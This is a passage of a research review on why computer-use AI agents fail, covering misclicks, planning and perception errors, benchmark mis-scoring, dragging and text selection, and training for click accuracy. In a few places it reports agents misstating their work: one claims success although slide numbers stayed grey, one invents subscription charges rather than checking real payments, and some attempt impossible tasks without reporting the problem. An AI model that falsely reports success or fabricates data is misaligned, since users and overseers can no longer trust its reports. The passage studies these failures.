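The rule for a grounding loop detects repetition, which can have causes other than grounding errors. Two runs published in *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate this. In the first, a user asked for a PDF to be protected with a password. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 repeatedly clicked and typed at the password field while the screen stayed the same. Some of its early clicks fell well below the field, but several later ones were at the same height as the click with which a rival agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, successfully selected it. Claude had first ticked a box labelled "Require password to open the document", which UI-TARS-1.5 never clicked. UI-TARS-1.5 described the field as greyed out but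 attributed this to a slow system. It was probably clicking a field that the program had disabled, so better aim would not have helped. The run would still have met the rule, because the screen didn't change and the clicks were close together.

In the second run, an agent using o3 had to replace a word throughout a document and highlight the new word in red. It spent most of its 50 steps opening the formatting window, confirming the colour and opening the window again. Most of these clicks did what the agent intended, but it kept returning to a setting it had already made.

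Wang and colleagues also measured how much of each run consisted of three or more nearly identical actions in a row. Agents that repeated themselves more had lower success rates and lost more comparisons, so repetition was still a useful warning sign in 2025, whatever its cause.

### Actions that never became clicks

Some failures happened before the agent moved the mouse. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten agents on 416 desktop tasks, more than half of them adapted from OSWorld, and attributed about 15% of failures to "poor instruction following". Here the term means breaking the rules for output, not ignoring what the user wants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, issued a command called OPEN_FILE_EXPLORER, although the harness accepted only basic mouse and keyboard actions. The computer did nothing in response, even though the plan may have been sensible and no click had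 missed.

Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, saw a similar problem in a two-billion-parameter model. It sometimes wrote coordinates with mismatched brackets, such as "[19,60)", which the harness couldn't read even when the intended target was right. Luo and colleagues inspected failed OSWorld runs by hand and described two other kinds of failure: readable coordinates that missed the intended element, and repeated faulty actions. They give no counts, and the two kinds can overlap, since a repeated action may also have bad coordinates.

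Chen and colleagues report no failure share other than the 15%, so how the other 85% divides between misclicks and planning errors is unknown. They base their analysis on "representative failure cases" and do not state who labelled them or how runs with several faults were classified. They also sorted the tasks by how much the agent had to decide for itself, which makes their success rates more informative about clicking.

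| Agent | User specifies each operation (25 tasks) | Agent makes a simple plan (234) | Agent adapts to surprises (115) | Agent manages a complex workflow (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% |

When a specialised grounding model handled the clicking for GPT-4o, the agent completed ten of the 25 simplest tasks instead of three. Its success rate also rose more than tenfold on tasks that needed a simple plan. On the two harder levels, the grounding model made almost no difference. Clicking was therefore an obstacle in 2025, but partly removing it helped only on tasks that posed few other difficulties.

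UI-TARS-72B, the best agent on the simplest level, failed 13 of the 25 tasks even though the user had already specified the operations. Chen and colleagues note that specialised models still had trouble locating targets without text, such as a green block on the screen. This matches the low scores for icons in ScreenSpot-Pro.

On the harder levels, the examples are mostly of wrong choices and bad plans. An agent that should have deleted only the YouTube entries from a browser's history started deleting everything. Another hid the controls it needed by switching a video to theatre mode before resizing it. A third started filling in a form before reading the email that contained the information. Agents also tended to assume that their previous action had worked.

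### Tasks set by users

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a script can check, and these may not resemble what people ask agents to do. On the Computer Agent Arena platform, users wrote their own tasks and watched two anonymous agents attempt them on identical machines. After filtering, Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 comparisons covering 12 agents. Users judged just over half of the most successful agents' runs to be correct.

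Wang and colleagues list four weaknesses: mistakes in choosing and using tools, memory lapses over long tasks, failure to seek missing information, and imprecise grounding or actions. The list has no counts and isn't ranked by frequency, so grounding's place at the end doesn't mean it was the least common. They also write that many failed runs came from "common issues", such as misclicked buttons and planning errors, but set these aside to discuss subtler problems that scripted benchmarks tend to miss.

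The labels don't establish how common each problem was. Users picked the better run and marked each one correct, partially correct or wrong. They could also flag individual steps for grounding errors, privacy violations or self-correction, so a single run could have several flags. Wang and colleagues don't report totals for the flags, and the error categories are their own. They checked the consistency of other labels by having three people judge the same 100 runs. Agreement on correctness was fairly good (0.78, where 1 is perfect), but the check didn't cover types of error.

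Tool errors appear on the list partly because some newer agents do much of their work without a mouse. CoAct-1, which can write and run code, completed 60.1% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld, but users judged only 41.8% of its runs correct. It often used code for jobs that needed only a few clicks, and when the code failed, nothing on the screen showed why.

The memory lapses occurred in long or repetitive jobs, such as converting several files or compiling a season's statistics, where agents lost track of what they had done. Agents also ran into trouble when a request left out information, such as a file's location, and they guessed instead of asking. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more comparisons than those that asked none.

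The last category, imprecise actions, only partly overlaps with misclicks. It includes scrolling badly, clicking on things that don't respond, and adding new text to a field instead of replacing the old text. An agent that makes the text-field error may have clicked exactly where it meant to. Wang and colleagues place imprecise actions between planning and grounding errors.

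## Root causes of failed runs in the 2026 studies

OSWorld's 2024 analysis found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of failed runs. In four studies from 2026, clicking errors were not the largest category.

Sun and colleagues let annotators tag a failed run with several errors. The other three studies give each run a single root cause. *CUADebug* (Zhang and colleagues) does this in CUAErrorBench, its set of labelled failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* does it in its audit, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does it in OS-RecoveryEval, which is built from failures on long tasks. The table groups labels that roughly correspond.

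| Study | Failed runs | Clicking and grounding | Reasoning and planning | Perception | Checking results and stopping | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (tags overlap) | 579 | – | 86% | – | under reasoning | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 204 | 12.3% | 53.9% | 17.6% | under reasoning | 16.2% |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 122 | 7.4% | 35.2% | no label | 39.3% | 18.0% |
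| Hu and colleagues | 619 | 13.3% | 21.2% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 5.8% |

The agents that the studies name do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, the two best models in OpenAI's single-click results.

### Runs with several errors

Sun and colleagues needed runs with reliable human verdicts to test how well AI models judge agents' work. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks for live websites and for Windows, Ubuntu and Android machines, and kept the roughly 800 that passed peer review. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks, taking up to 100 steps. Three annotators then judged each run independently. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 1,019 runs, of which 579 failed.

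Annotators tagged 86% of the failures with a reasoning or planning error, a broad label that covers bad plans, ignorance of the software, stopping too early and repeating the same actions in a loop. An action error occurs only when the plan and the intended target are right but the command is wrong, for instance because its coordinates are inaccurate.

Misclicks alone could explain at most 14% of the failures, about 81 runs, because the other 86% involved a reasoning or planning error. Some of those 81 runs failed because the agent misread the screen or forgot something. The figures don't show how many of the 86% also contained a misclick. An agent that misses a button twenty times, for example, could get an action tag for the misses and a reasoning tag for repeating the same failed click.

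One grading rule probably raised the share of reasoning errors: an agent failed if it gave an answer without finding or checking it in the environment, even if the answer was correct. The published agreement figures cover the verdicts, not the error tags. The error profile pools all four model families, and agents differed in how much they had to aim their clicks. Some could use the command line, and agents on Ubuntu, the platform with the most runs, described their target in words instead of giving coordinates.

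### The first error in OSWorld runs

CUAErrorBench contains 204 failed OSWorld runs: 144 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 50 steps, and 30 each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Claude completed 203 of 361 tasks, so the 144 runs cover most of its 158 failures.

Two researchers labelled each run separately. They agreed on the broad category of the root cause in 94.6% of cases and on its exact step in 85.8%. They resolved disagreements by discussion. The labelling screen showed an AI debugger's diagnosis, which may have increased their agreement.

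Reasoning and control errors caused 110 failures, perception errors caused 36, and grounding and interaction errors caused 25. The agent targeted the wrong coordinates or element in 21 of those 25 runs and used the wrong kind of click, drag or text entry in the other four.

In a typical case from an earlier draft by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to turn the faint slide numbers in a presentation red. It tried to select the number itself, but its single click selected the frame around it. The number stayed grey after the agent applied the formatting, but the agent reported success.

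That draft covered 184 runs. The later version adds 20 in which the agent attempted a task designed to be impossible instead of reporting the problem. The number of grounding errors stayed at 25, but their share fell from 13.6% to 12.3% because the total number of runs grew.

Grounding and interaction errors caused 11 of Claude's 144 failures (8%), 6 of Gemini's 30 (20%) and 8 of Qwen's 30 (27%). With only 30 failed runs, Gemini's true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 37%. The tasks also differed, as a third of Claude's runs involved several programs, compared with four of the 30 for each of the other models. These errors were the root cause of failure in about 3% of the 361 tasks Claude attempted.

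Some misclicks may be hidden among the reasoning errors. In nine runs, the agent's action contradicted its stated plan, and in 15 the action was the right type but had the wrong parameters. Adding all 24 to the 21 runs with a wrong target gives a generous estimate that misclicks caused 22% of all failures. The estimate is 15% for Claude and 40% each for Gemini and Qwen. Even by this estimate, most failures had other causes, but clicking looks like a much bigger problem for Gemini and Qwen.

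Claude more often failed because it wasted steps on an inefficient strategy (20 runs) or misjudged whether it had finished (17). Qwen most often failed because it divided the task into the wrong steps or left some out (11 of its 30 failures).

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether pointing out the first error would help a failed run succeed. They restored each of Claude's 144 failed runs to the step before the root cause and let Claude continue. It completed 14% of the tasks when it had only a record of its previous attempt, and 32% when it also received the human diagnosis and a suggested correction. Most runs failed again even with this help, so a root cause is not necessarily the only obstacle in a run.

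### Failures that weren't the agent's fault

A benchmark's scoring script can record a failure when the agent has done nothing wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 recorded failures, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks. In 16 of the 150, the agent had completed the task. For example, one web agent had correctly listed five book recommendations, but the script rejected its answer.

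Another seven tasks were broken. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information, and some web tasks involved search engines that didn't work or CAPTCHAs. Five more cases were unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

The audit assigned 48 of these (39.3%) to verification and feedback, 43 (35.2%) to planning and 17 (13.9%) to execution. Only nine of the execution errors were grounding errors; the rest were invalid tool arguments or lost information. The most common single fault, found in 36 runs (29.5%), was repeating an action without detecting that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

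That agent apparently hit the button it wanted, but other repetitions may have begun with a misclick, since clicking on blank space also changes nothing. Under the earliest-failure rule, the root cause may then be the failure to notice the miss rather than the miss itself. A run in which the agent kept missing a button could therefore count as a feedback failure here, while Abhyankar and colleagues counted repeated misses as grounding failures in 2025.

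The audit doesn't name the models behind the runs or describe how the web agents chose their targets. If they selected elements by number, coordinate errors were impossible in 75 of the 122 failures, and the harness could partly explain the low share of grounding errors. But even if all nine grounding errors had occurred in the 47 genuine OSWorld failures, they would account for only 19% of that group. The web runs also come from AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, so they show how somewhat older agents behaved.

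The labels are less certain than those in CUAErrorBench. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs, but their agreement on the type of failure was only moderate, at 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the AI labels. The models alone decided the labels for the other 46.

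AI labellers may also overlook bad clicks if they rely on the agent's text, which may not match where the click landed. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record, AI judges changed 22.7% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded. When the screenshots were changed instead, the judges changed only 5% to 7%. On a set of especially hard cases, the judges also missed perception and action failures more often than planning failures.

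### Long tasks that agents failed three times

Hu and colleagues studied much longer runs, averaging about 60 steps. Their 184 tasks come from MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including banking, email and shopping. Roughly two thirds of the runs involve more than one application.

GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68.9% and Kimi-K3 completed 66.9%. EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B each completed between 5% and 18%, and together they account for 482 of the 619 failures.

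Annotators again labelled the earliest uncorrected error in each run. Perception errors were the most common, at 36.1%. Termination errors, where the agent stopped too early or used up its steps, made up 23.5%, planning errors 21.2% and execution errors 19.1%.

The execution errors consist of choosing the wrong control (7.3% of all failures), grounding failures, or misclicks (6.0%), and typing or parameter errors (5.8%). None of the other three studies counts misclicks separately from choosing the wrong control. The two were about equally common here, so a study that combines them could report about twice as many "grounding errors" as there were misclicks.

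The 6.0% includes more than coordinate errors. In one case, Qwen3.5 opened the right window for writing a post and began typing, but the text field didn't have keyboard focus, so the words went into the browser's search bar. Hu and colleagues labelled this a grounding failure because the agent had chosen the right target.

Some misclicks may also be counted under other labels. The largest type of perception error, at 12.6% of all failures, is the "ineffective action", which neither advances the task nor changes the screen as intended. A click on blank space fits that description. If all ineffective actions were misclicks, the share of failures due to misclicks would rise from 6.0% to 18.6%.

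The annotators were ten graduate students. A second annotator checked 30% of the weaker agents' runs, but the published figures measure agreement on whether a run succeeded, not on the type of error.

The way Hu and colleagues selected failures could also hide misclicks. Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task entered the data only if all three attempts failed. If a misclick randomly spoiled one attempt in five at a task the agent could otherwise do, it would spoil all three only 0.8% of the time. A misunderstanding that recurred on every attempt would always put the task in the data.

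This filter seems to have removed few failures. The published success rates imply about 638 failures each time the six agents attempted the full set of tasks. If those rates come from the same three attempts, 619 of the 638, or 97%, were on tasks that the agent failed every time. Misclicks that caused only one or two of the three attempts to fail were therefore rare. Hu and colleagues also kept only the failed attempt with the highest partial score out of the three at each task. This rule may matter more, because it could favour runs with fewer slips.

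### Restarting a run after its first error

Execution slips are usually visible in the next screenshot. If an agent clicks the wrong icon, the wrong window opens, and if it types in the wrong place, the intended field stays empty. But after a planning or perception error, the screen often looks normal.

One task asked for a wage figure from the most recent tax return filed for an earlier year. EvoCUA-32B could see the 2023 and 2024 returns but opened the 2023 one instead of the 2024 one. The click worked and the page showed a real tax return, so nothing on the screen indicated a mistake. In another run, an agent made up subscription charges at step 14 instead of checking the real payments. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. High-level errors like these stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the end of the run.

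Hu and colleagues tested whether agents could recover from their own errors. They replayed each failed run, correcting any unrelated mistakes made before the root cause. They then returned control to the same agent immediately after the root-cause error and, where the run allowed, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 starting points. From each one, the agent continued once without help, once after a warning that an earlier step contained an error, and once after being told the error's step, application and type.

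Agents completed 4.5% of the tasks without help, 6.4% with the warning and 10.0% with the full description. For the three stronger agents, these figures were 18%, 24% and 37%.

When agents resumed right after an error without help, they recovered from 33 of the 118 execution errors (28%) but only 15 of the other 501 errors (3%). They recovered from none of the planning errors. Hints didn't increase the number of recoveries from execution errors. Of the 15 additional recoveries after a warning, 13 were from perception errors. Naming the error was followed by 23 additional recoveries, including 19 from planning errors.

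The agents left all 33 execution errors uncorrected in the original runs but fixed them when given a second chance. Agents presumably correct many other slips during normal runs, and those never become root causes. Misclicks are therefore probably more common among an agent's actions than among its failures.

The recovery rate fell from 7.8% immediately after an error to 2.0% once it had gone uncorrected for 20 steps, and to zero after 25. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, and Hu and colleagues attribute much of the final drop to the loss of the screenshot from the faulty step. But the evidence for a sudden drop is weak, because few runs were still recoverable after 20 steps and only 19 of the 180 restarts at 25 steps belonged to the three stronger agents.

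Difficulty finding the error explained only some of the failures. When the mistake was in an application the agent had since left, unaided agents went back to that application in 33% of runs. Agents that were told where the mistake was went back in 93% of runs, but completed only 9% of the tasks.

An AI model decided which recoveries succeeded. In a check of 245 runs, the model and human judges each accepted 29, but they had only 22 of those in common, so small differences between conditions may not be reliable.

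Hu and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker agents. Execution errors make up 9.7% of the starting points for the three stronger agents and 20.1% for the others. These percentages aren't shares of failed runs, because one failed run can have up to six starting points, and errors that stay hidden longer produce more of them. The difference therefore may not mean that better agents fail less often through bad clicks and typing.

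The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many failed runs execution errors caused. The 9.7% represents 37 starting points, which can come from at most 37 runs. They must come from at least 17, because agents recovered immediately from 33 execution errors, and the weaker agents made only 16 immediate recoveries of any kind. Execution errors therefore caused between 12% and 27% of the stronger agents' 137 failures, and between 17% and 21% of the weaker agents' 482. These ranges overlap, so the share may not have been smaller for the stronger agents.

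Execution errors were the root cause of failure in at most 7% of the tasks the stronger agents attempted, compared with at least 15% for the weaker ones. More accurate clicking may not be the only reason for the difference. All three stronger agents could use shell commands as well as the mouse, while EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B had to do everything through the graphical interface.

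## Scoring each step: clicks, drags and text selection

Scoring every step includes the slips that an agent corrected, which counts of root causes leave out. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored runs on 305 long desktop tasks this way and reported separate results for clicks, drags, typing and scrolling.

### How OSWorld-Pro scores a step

Each task consists of subgoals that the agent must complete in order. There are 2,814 subgoals in all, an average of 9.2 per task. In one task, the agent prepares a quarterly business review. It first creates a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, then adds totals and a bar chart, and later builds a report and a presentation from them. A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them.

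Annotators went through a recorded run of each task and answered four questions about every step:

- Which subgoal does the step target?
- Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
- Does the step make observable progress toward it?
- Does the step complete it?

The runs had about 16,800 steps in total, which produced 67,264 labels. Labelling one task took a person 5 to 20 hours, so Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to score the 14 models they compared. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives a whole run at once, including the agent's reasoning and screenshots with each action drawn on them, and answers the same four questions.

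The progression likelihood of an action type c is

P(c) = (steps of type c that advance a feasible subgoal) / (all steps of type c that target a feasible subgoal)

An agent that makes 200 clicks toward feasible subgoals, 180 of which bring it closer, scores 90% for clicks.

A click can fail to make progress without being a misclick, for example when the agent chooses the wrong menu. The labelling rules also count redundant clicks, and usually clicks that check finished work, as making no progress. The share of clicks without progress is therefore a rough upper limit on the misclick rate. It also counts every repeat of a failed click.

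### Results for clicks

The table shows the progression likelihood for ten of the 14 models, in percent.

| Model | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0 | 44.9 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
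| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 29.6 | 11.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |

If the judge is right, misclicks made up at most 7.5% of Opus 4.8's clicks toward feasible subgoals, 13.7% of Opus 4.7's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. In one of MiniMax M3's runs, the agent tried to close a window but clicked beside the "x" button. Wang and colleagues found that such basic failures were frequent in MiniMax M3's runs and rare in those of Claude and GPT-5.6, but they give no counts. A harness that converted coordinates wrongly could produce similar misses, but that seems unlikely to be the main cause, because MiniMax M3 completes 75.2% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

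A model's click score is easier to interpret alongside its keyboard score. MiniMax M3 made progress with 78.2% of its keyboard actions, twice the rate for its clicks, so its main problem was probably with the pointer. It also averaged 64 steps on each feasible subgoal it failed to complete, and many of its failed clicks may have been repeats. Kimi K3 did poorly with every type of action, which suggests a broader problem. It also tended to combine several actions in one step, so a click and the typing that followed it may have been judged together.

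Model size doesn't explain the differences. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress with 82.7% of its clicks, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5 122B, an older and much larger model from the same family. Wang and colleagues suspect that the newer model was deliberately trained to work with graphical interfaces.

Seven of the ten models in the table made progress more often with the keyboard than with clicks, but in an earlier step-by-step test, mouse actions did better than typing. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which released open training data and models for computer use, compared agents' actions with human demonstrations of 100 tasks. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent matched an accepted action on 71.7% of steps that required coordinates and 57.3% of those that required text or key presses. OpenCUA-32B scored 81.9% and 66.1%. These scores measure agreement with a person's solution, so a sensible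 alternative could count as an error.

### How far to trust the judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its answers with the annotators' labels. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. The judge scored 94.3 on whether a step completed its subgoal, close to the 97.6 of a second person who labelled the same runs independently. It scored only 74.7 on whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1 for the second person.

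Judging progress is partly subjective. If an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it did or did not make progress. A difference of two or three points between models, like the one between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on clicks, may therefore mean little, especially since each model attempted the tasks only once. The judge's subjectivity is much less likely to explain the gap of more than 50 points between Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3.

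The judge also underestimated how many steps were infeasible, labeling 5.1% that way when people labeled 15.3%. If the judge's labels determined which steps counted, the scores include some clicks that could not have succeeded no matter how well the agent aimed.

The scores for drags and moves need the most caution. In the runs that people labelled, about 60% of actions were clicks of some kind and 31% were keyboard actions. Pointer moves made up 2.3%, and the published breakdown contains no drags. *OSWorld-Pro* reports a score for any type of action that a model used at least five times, so some scores could be based on as few as five attempts. Many of the actions in this column may also be plain moves. Some models first move the pointer to the starting point and then drag, and the first step may change nothing on the screen.

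All 14 models scored lower on drags and moves than on clicks. Opus 4.8 scored 33 points higher than Opus 4.7 on drags and moves, but only 6 points higher on clicks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 specifically on pointer control.

### Why dragging is harder than clicking

Hu, Lin and Shou (2025), in *ShowUI-π*, describe clicks and drags in the same notation, as a series of pointer positions and button states:

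click: (x₁, y₁, down), (x₁, y₁, up)

drag: (x₁, y₁, down), (x₂, y₂, down), …, (xₙ, yₙ, up)

A click needs one correct position, but a drag needs at least two, with the button held down between them. If an agent gets each endpoint right 90% of the time, independently of the other, it gets both right only 81% of the time. In drawing tasks, the path between the endpoints matters too. On 505 drag tasks that included handwriting, rotating slide elements and solving picture puzzles, OpenAI's Operator scored 13.27 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 computer-use model scored 22.18.

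The endpoints of a drag are often hard to define. A button has visible edges and usually its own entry in a web page's code. A paragraph may have its own entry too, but Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Clicking* that a sentence or a few words within it usually don't. The 70% mark on a slider has no visible edges either. Unclear endpoints also make training examples harder to collect. The largest click dataset listed in *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) has 13 million examples, while the largest earlier drag dataset has 161,000.

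Models seem to have more trouble with where a drag ends than with where it starts. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) tested models in Scratch, where users build programs by snapping blocks together. Each of the 60 tasks required a single drag, so there was almost nothing to plan, yet the best model, GPT-5, completed only 14. Models did better when they were given the correct starting position, but they still often dropped the block in the wrong place.

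Small open models have the same weakness on websites. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 65 simulated websites and scored each skill separately. Of the seven skill groups, dragging was the weakest for every agent. Its average success rate was 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest group. The published percentages are consistent with only 17 drag items, of which the best agents passed four. Agents built specifically for web or computer use were worse at dragging than general models, although they were better at common actions such as typing. Pham-Dinh and colleagues suspect that training on complete tasks gives models too little practice with rare actions. They labelled 15,700 tasks from four web benchmarks by the skills required, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging.

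Larger models also struggle with drags. In June 2026, Bout and colleagues reported in *DragOn* that every frontier model they tested scored below 30% on text highlighting, cell selection, resizing and sliders. The 74.3% for Opus 4.8 in OSWorld-Pro is consistent with this because that score includes plain moves and gives credit for partial progress. In *DragOn*, the model has to predict both endpoints from one screenshot and can't correct a near miss. A slider's release point has to fall in an area 10 pixels square. For resizing and rotation, the test accepts only one small area, although other release points would have the same effect, so those results somewhat understate what the models can do.

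### Selecting the 2 in H2O

Dragging across text requires especially fine aim. *OPENCUA* examined failed OSWorld runs and gives the example of turning the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. The agent had to select only the 2, but it often selected neighbouring characters too. In other edits, an agent inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the result correct. The paper lists six kinds of failure: these precision errors, missing knowledge of the software, repeated actions, poor decisions about when to stop, trouble with long tasks and failure to recover from mistakes. It doesn't report how common each kind was.

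Liao and colleagues tested text selection on 5,333 examples from Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. Both ends of the selection had to fall on the right words and within 3 pixels of the marked points. The test allowed for the way programs snap a selection to the end of a line when the pointer overshoots. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent selected exactly the right text in 16.0% of its attempts, and Anthropic's computer-use agent in 18.1%.

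These percentages cover only cases where the agent tried to drag. Claude tried in 47.4% of the examples, so it selected the right text in about 9% of all examples. Telling Claude in the prompt that the task required dragging raised its attempt rate to 96.9%, but its success rate per attempt fell slightly, to 16.6%.

Many of the errors were also more than a few pixels off. Both agents' endpoints were about ten words from the correct ones on average. Some large errors may dominate that average, but the errors suggest that the agents often looked in the wrong place. Crowded pages made the task harder. OpenAI's agent succeeded in 21.4% of attempts when the target text stood fairly alone and in 8.1% when other text closely surrounded it.

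Agents can sometimes select text without dragging. The OpenAI and Claude agents each completed two of three OSWorld tasks that involved text selection, often by clicking three or four times to select a sentence or paragraph. Triple-clicks also made up 2.7% of the actions in OSWorld-Pro's human-labelled runs. This shortcut can't select only the 2 in "H2O". An agent could instead use the keyboard to extend the selection by one character, but it would first have to place the cursor right beside the 2.

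Agents have probably become better at selecting text since 2025, but they still struggle with it. Opus 4.8's higher pointer score suggests improvement, although it doesn't measure text selection separately. No frontier model reached 30% on the set of *DragOn* items that includes text selection, which ranges from single characters to whole paragraphs. The effect on complete tasks is smaller than such scores suggest, since only 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks need any kind of drag, according to Bout and colleagues.

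### Setting a control to an exact value

An agent that finds the right slider still has to set it to the right value. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,209 screenshots from desktop, web and mobile software. For each screenshot, the model gives two points, one on the control and one where it must act to reach the requested state. If the task is to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%, for example, the second point has to fall in a narrow strip around the new position.

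The best model, UGround-7B, placed the first point correctly in 53.0% of cases and the second in 22.8%. The difference was clearest for sliders. UGround-7B found 82.1% of them but never gave the right point for the new value, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 54.7% and gave the right point for 11.6%. Steppers, which change a value with plus and minus buttons, were much easier. UGround-7B found 96.7% of them and gave the right second point for 80.0%, because the second step only requires clicking a button.

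Ji and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe the control and draw a box around the place to act, then gave it this box as a hint when it chose its point. Its success rate rose from 17.6% to 29.8% on mobile screens and from 0.7% to 15.4% on desktop screens. A description without a box made almost no difference, so the model's main difficulty was locating the spot.

The benchmark has serious limits. The models never moved a slider, so the "exact state" score mostly measures where they placed a point. They also couldn't see the result and adjust it. When two annotators independently drew the area for the second point, their boxes had a median overlap of only 68%. For seven types of control, including dropdowns and date pickers, all eight models in the detailed results scored zero even at finding the control, which is more likely due to a fault in the data or scoring than to a real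 inability in every model. The general models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are several generations old.

*ComponentBench* (2026) also supports the finding that precision matters. It tests agents on 97 kinds of interface component, including sliders and date pickers, and checks the outcome with a program. Of seven sources of difficulty, the precision a task required had the strongest correlation with failure (0.44), ahead of how hard the target was to reach (0.31). Agents that worked only from screenshots passed 83.0% of the easiest tasks and 49.5% of the hardest. With the accessibility tree, the pass rate fell less, from 87.7% to 71.4%.

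## Experiments on what makes clicking more accurate

Bad clicks have several causes, and researchers have tried different remedies. A model may not recognise the control, or may recognise it but fail to turn its position into coordinates. The target may be too small to make out in the image the model receives, or the model may guess a different place each time. Most of the experiments below use ScreenSpot-Pro, and only a few test whole tasks.

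### Training on labelled screens

A general vision-language model's training data may include few interface elements paired with their positions. In supervised training, researchers give the model a screenshot and an instruction and train it to reproduce a recorded position. Most of the examples come from web pages, because a program can read each element's position from the browser. The training set for *GUI-Actor* has 9.6 million labelled elements on about a million screenshots. Roughly 8 million of the elements come from web pages collected for an earlier model, UGround, and most of the rest come from Android phones. ScreenSpot-Pro therefore tests such models mainly on software that rarely appears in their training data.

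The models below all started from the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and write positions as text.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before further training | 1.6% |
| Text-coordinate baseline in *GUI-Actor* | 15.6% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Aguvis-7B | 22.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 35.7% |

Training on interface data improved accuracy every time, but by widely varying amounts. The data sets differ in size and content, and UI-TARS also used private data and extra training stages, so the table doesn't show which of these mattered most. UI-TARS-72B, a version ten times larger, scored only 38.1%.

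Model size made more difference in Seg2Click, where Wang and Huang trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same data. Accuracy rose from 44.3% with 0.8 billion parameters to 55.2% with 9 billion. Icon accuracy doubled, from 16.4% to 33.1%. On the smallest targets, which cover at most 0.01% of the screenshot (about 29 by 29 pixels on a 3840 by 2160 screen), it rose from 9.3% to 23.2%.

Supervised training can also make clicking worse if the examples contain long reasoning. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on steps with an average of 210 tokens of reasoning. If the click takes ten tokens, it makes up less than 5% of the text the model learns to reproduce, so errors in the coordinates have little effect on training. To counter this, *GUI-Libra* gives the action and its coordinates more weight and mixes in examples without reasoning.

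### Rewarding clicks that hit the target

Supervised training on a single point penalises a click elsewhere in the right button. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by rewarding the result of a click. The simplest reward is

R = 1 if the click is inside the target's box, and 0 otherwise.

Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same item several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If two of eight clicks hit, the average is 0.25, so each hit gets 0.75 and each miss gets −0.25. If all eight miss, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that item.

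Li, Hao and colleagues dealt with this partly by choosing better training examples for GUI-C². They had the base model try each item eight times and kept only the items it hit on some tries and missed on others. The final training set has just 4,624 examples.

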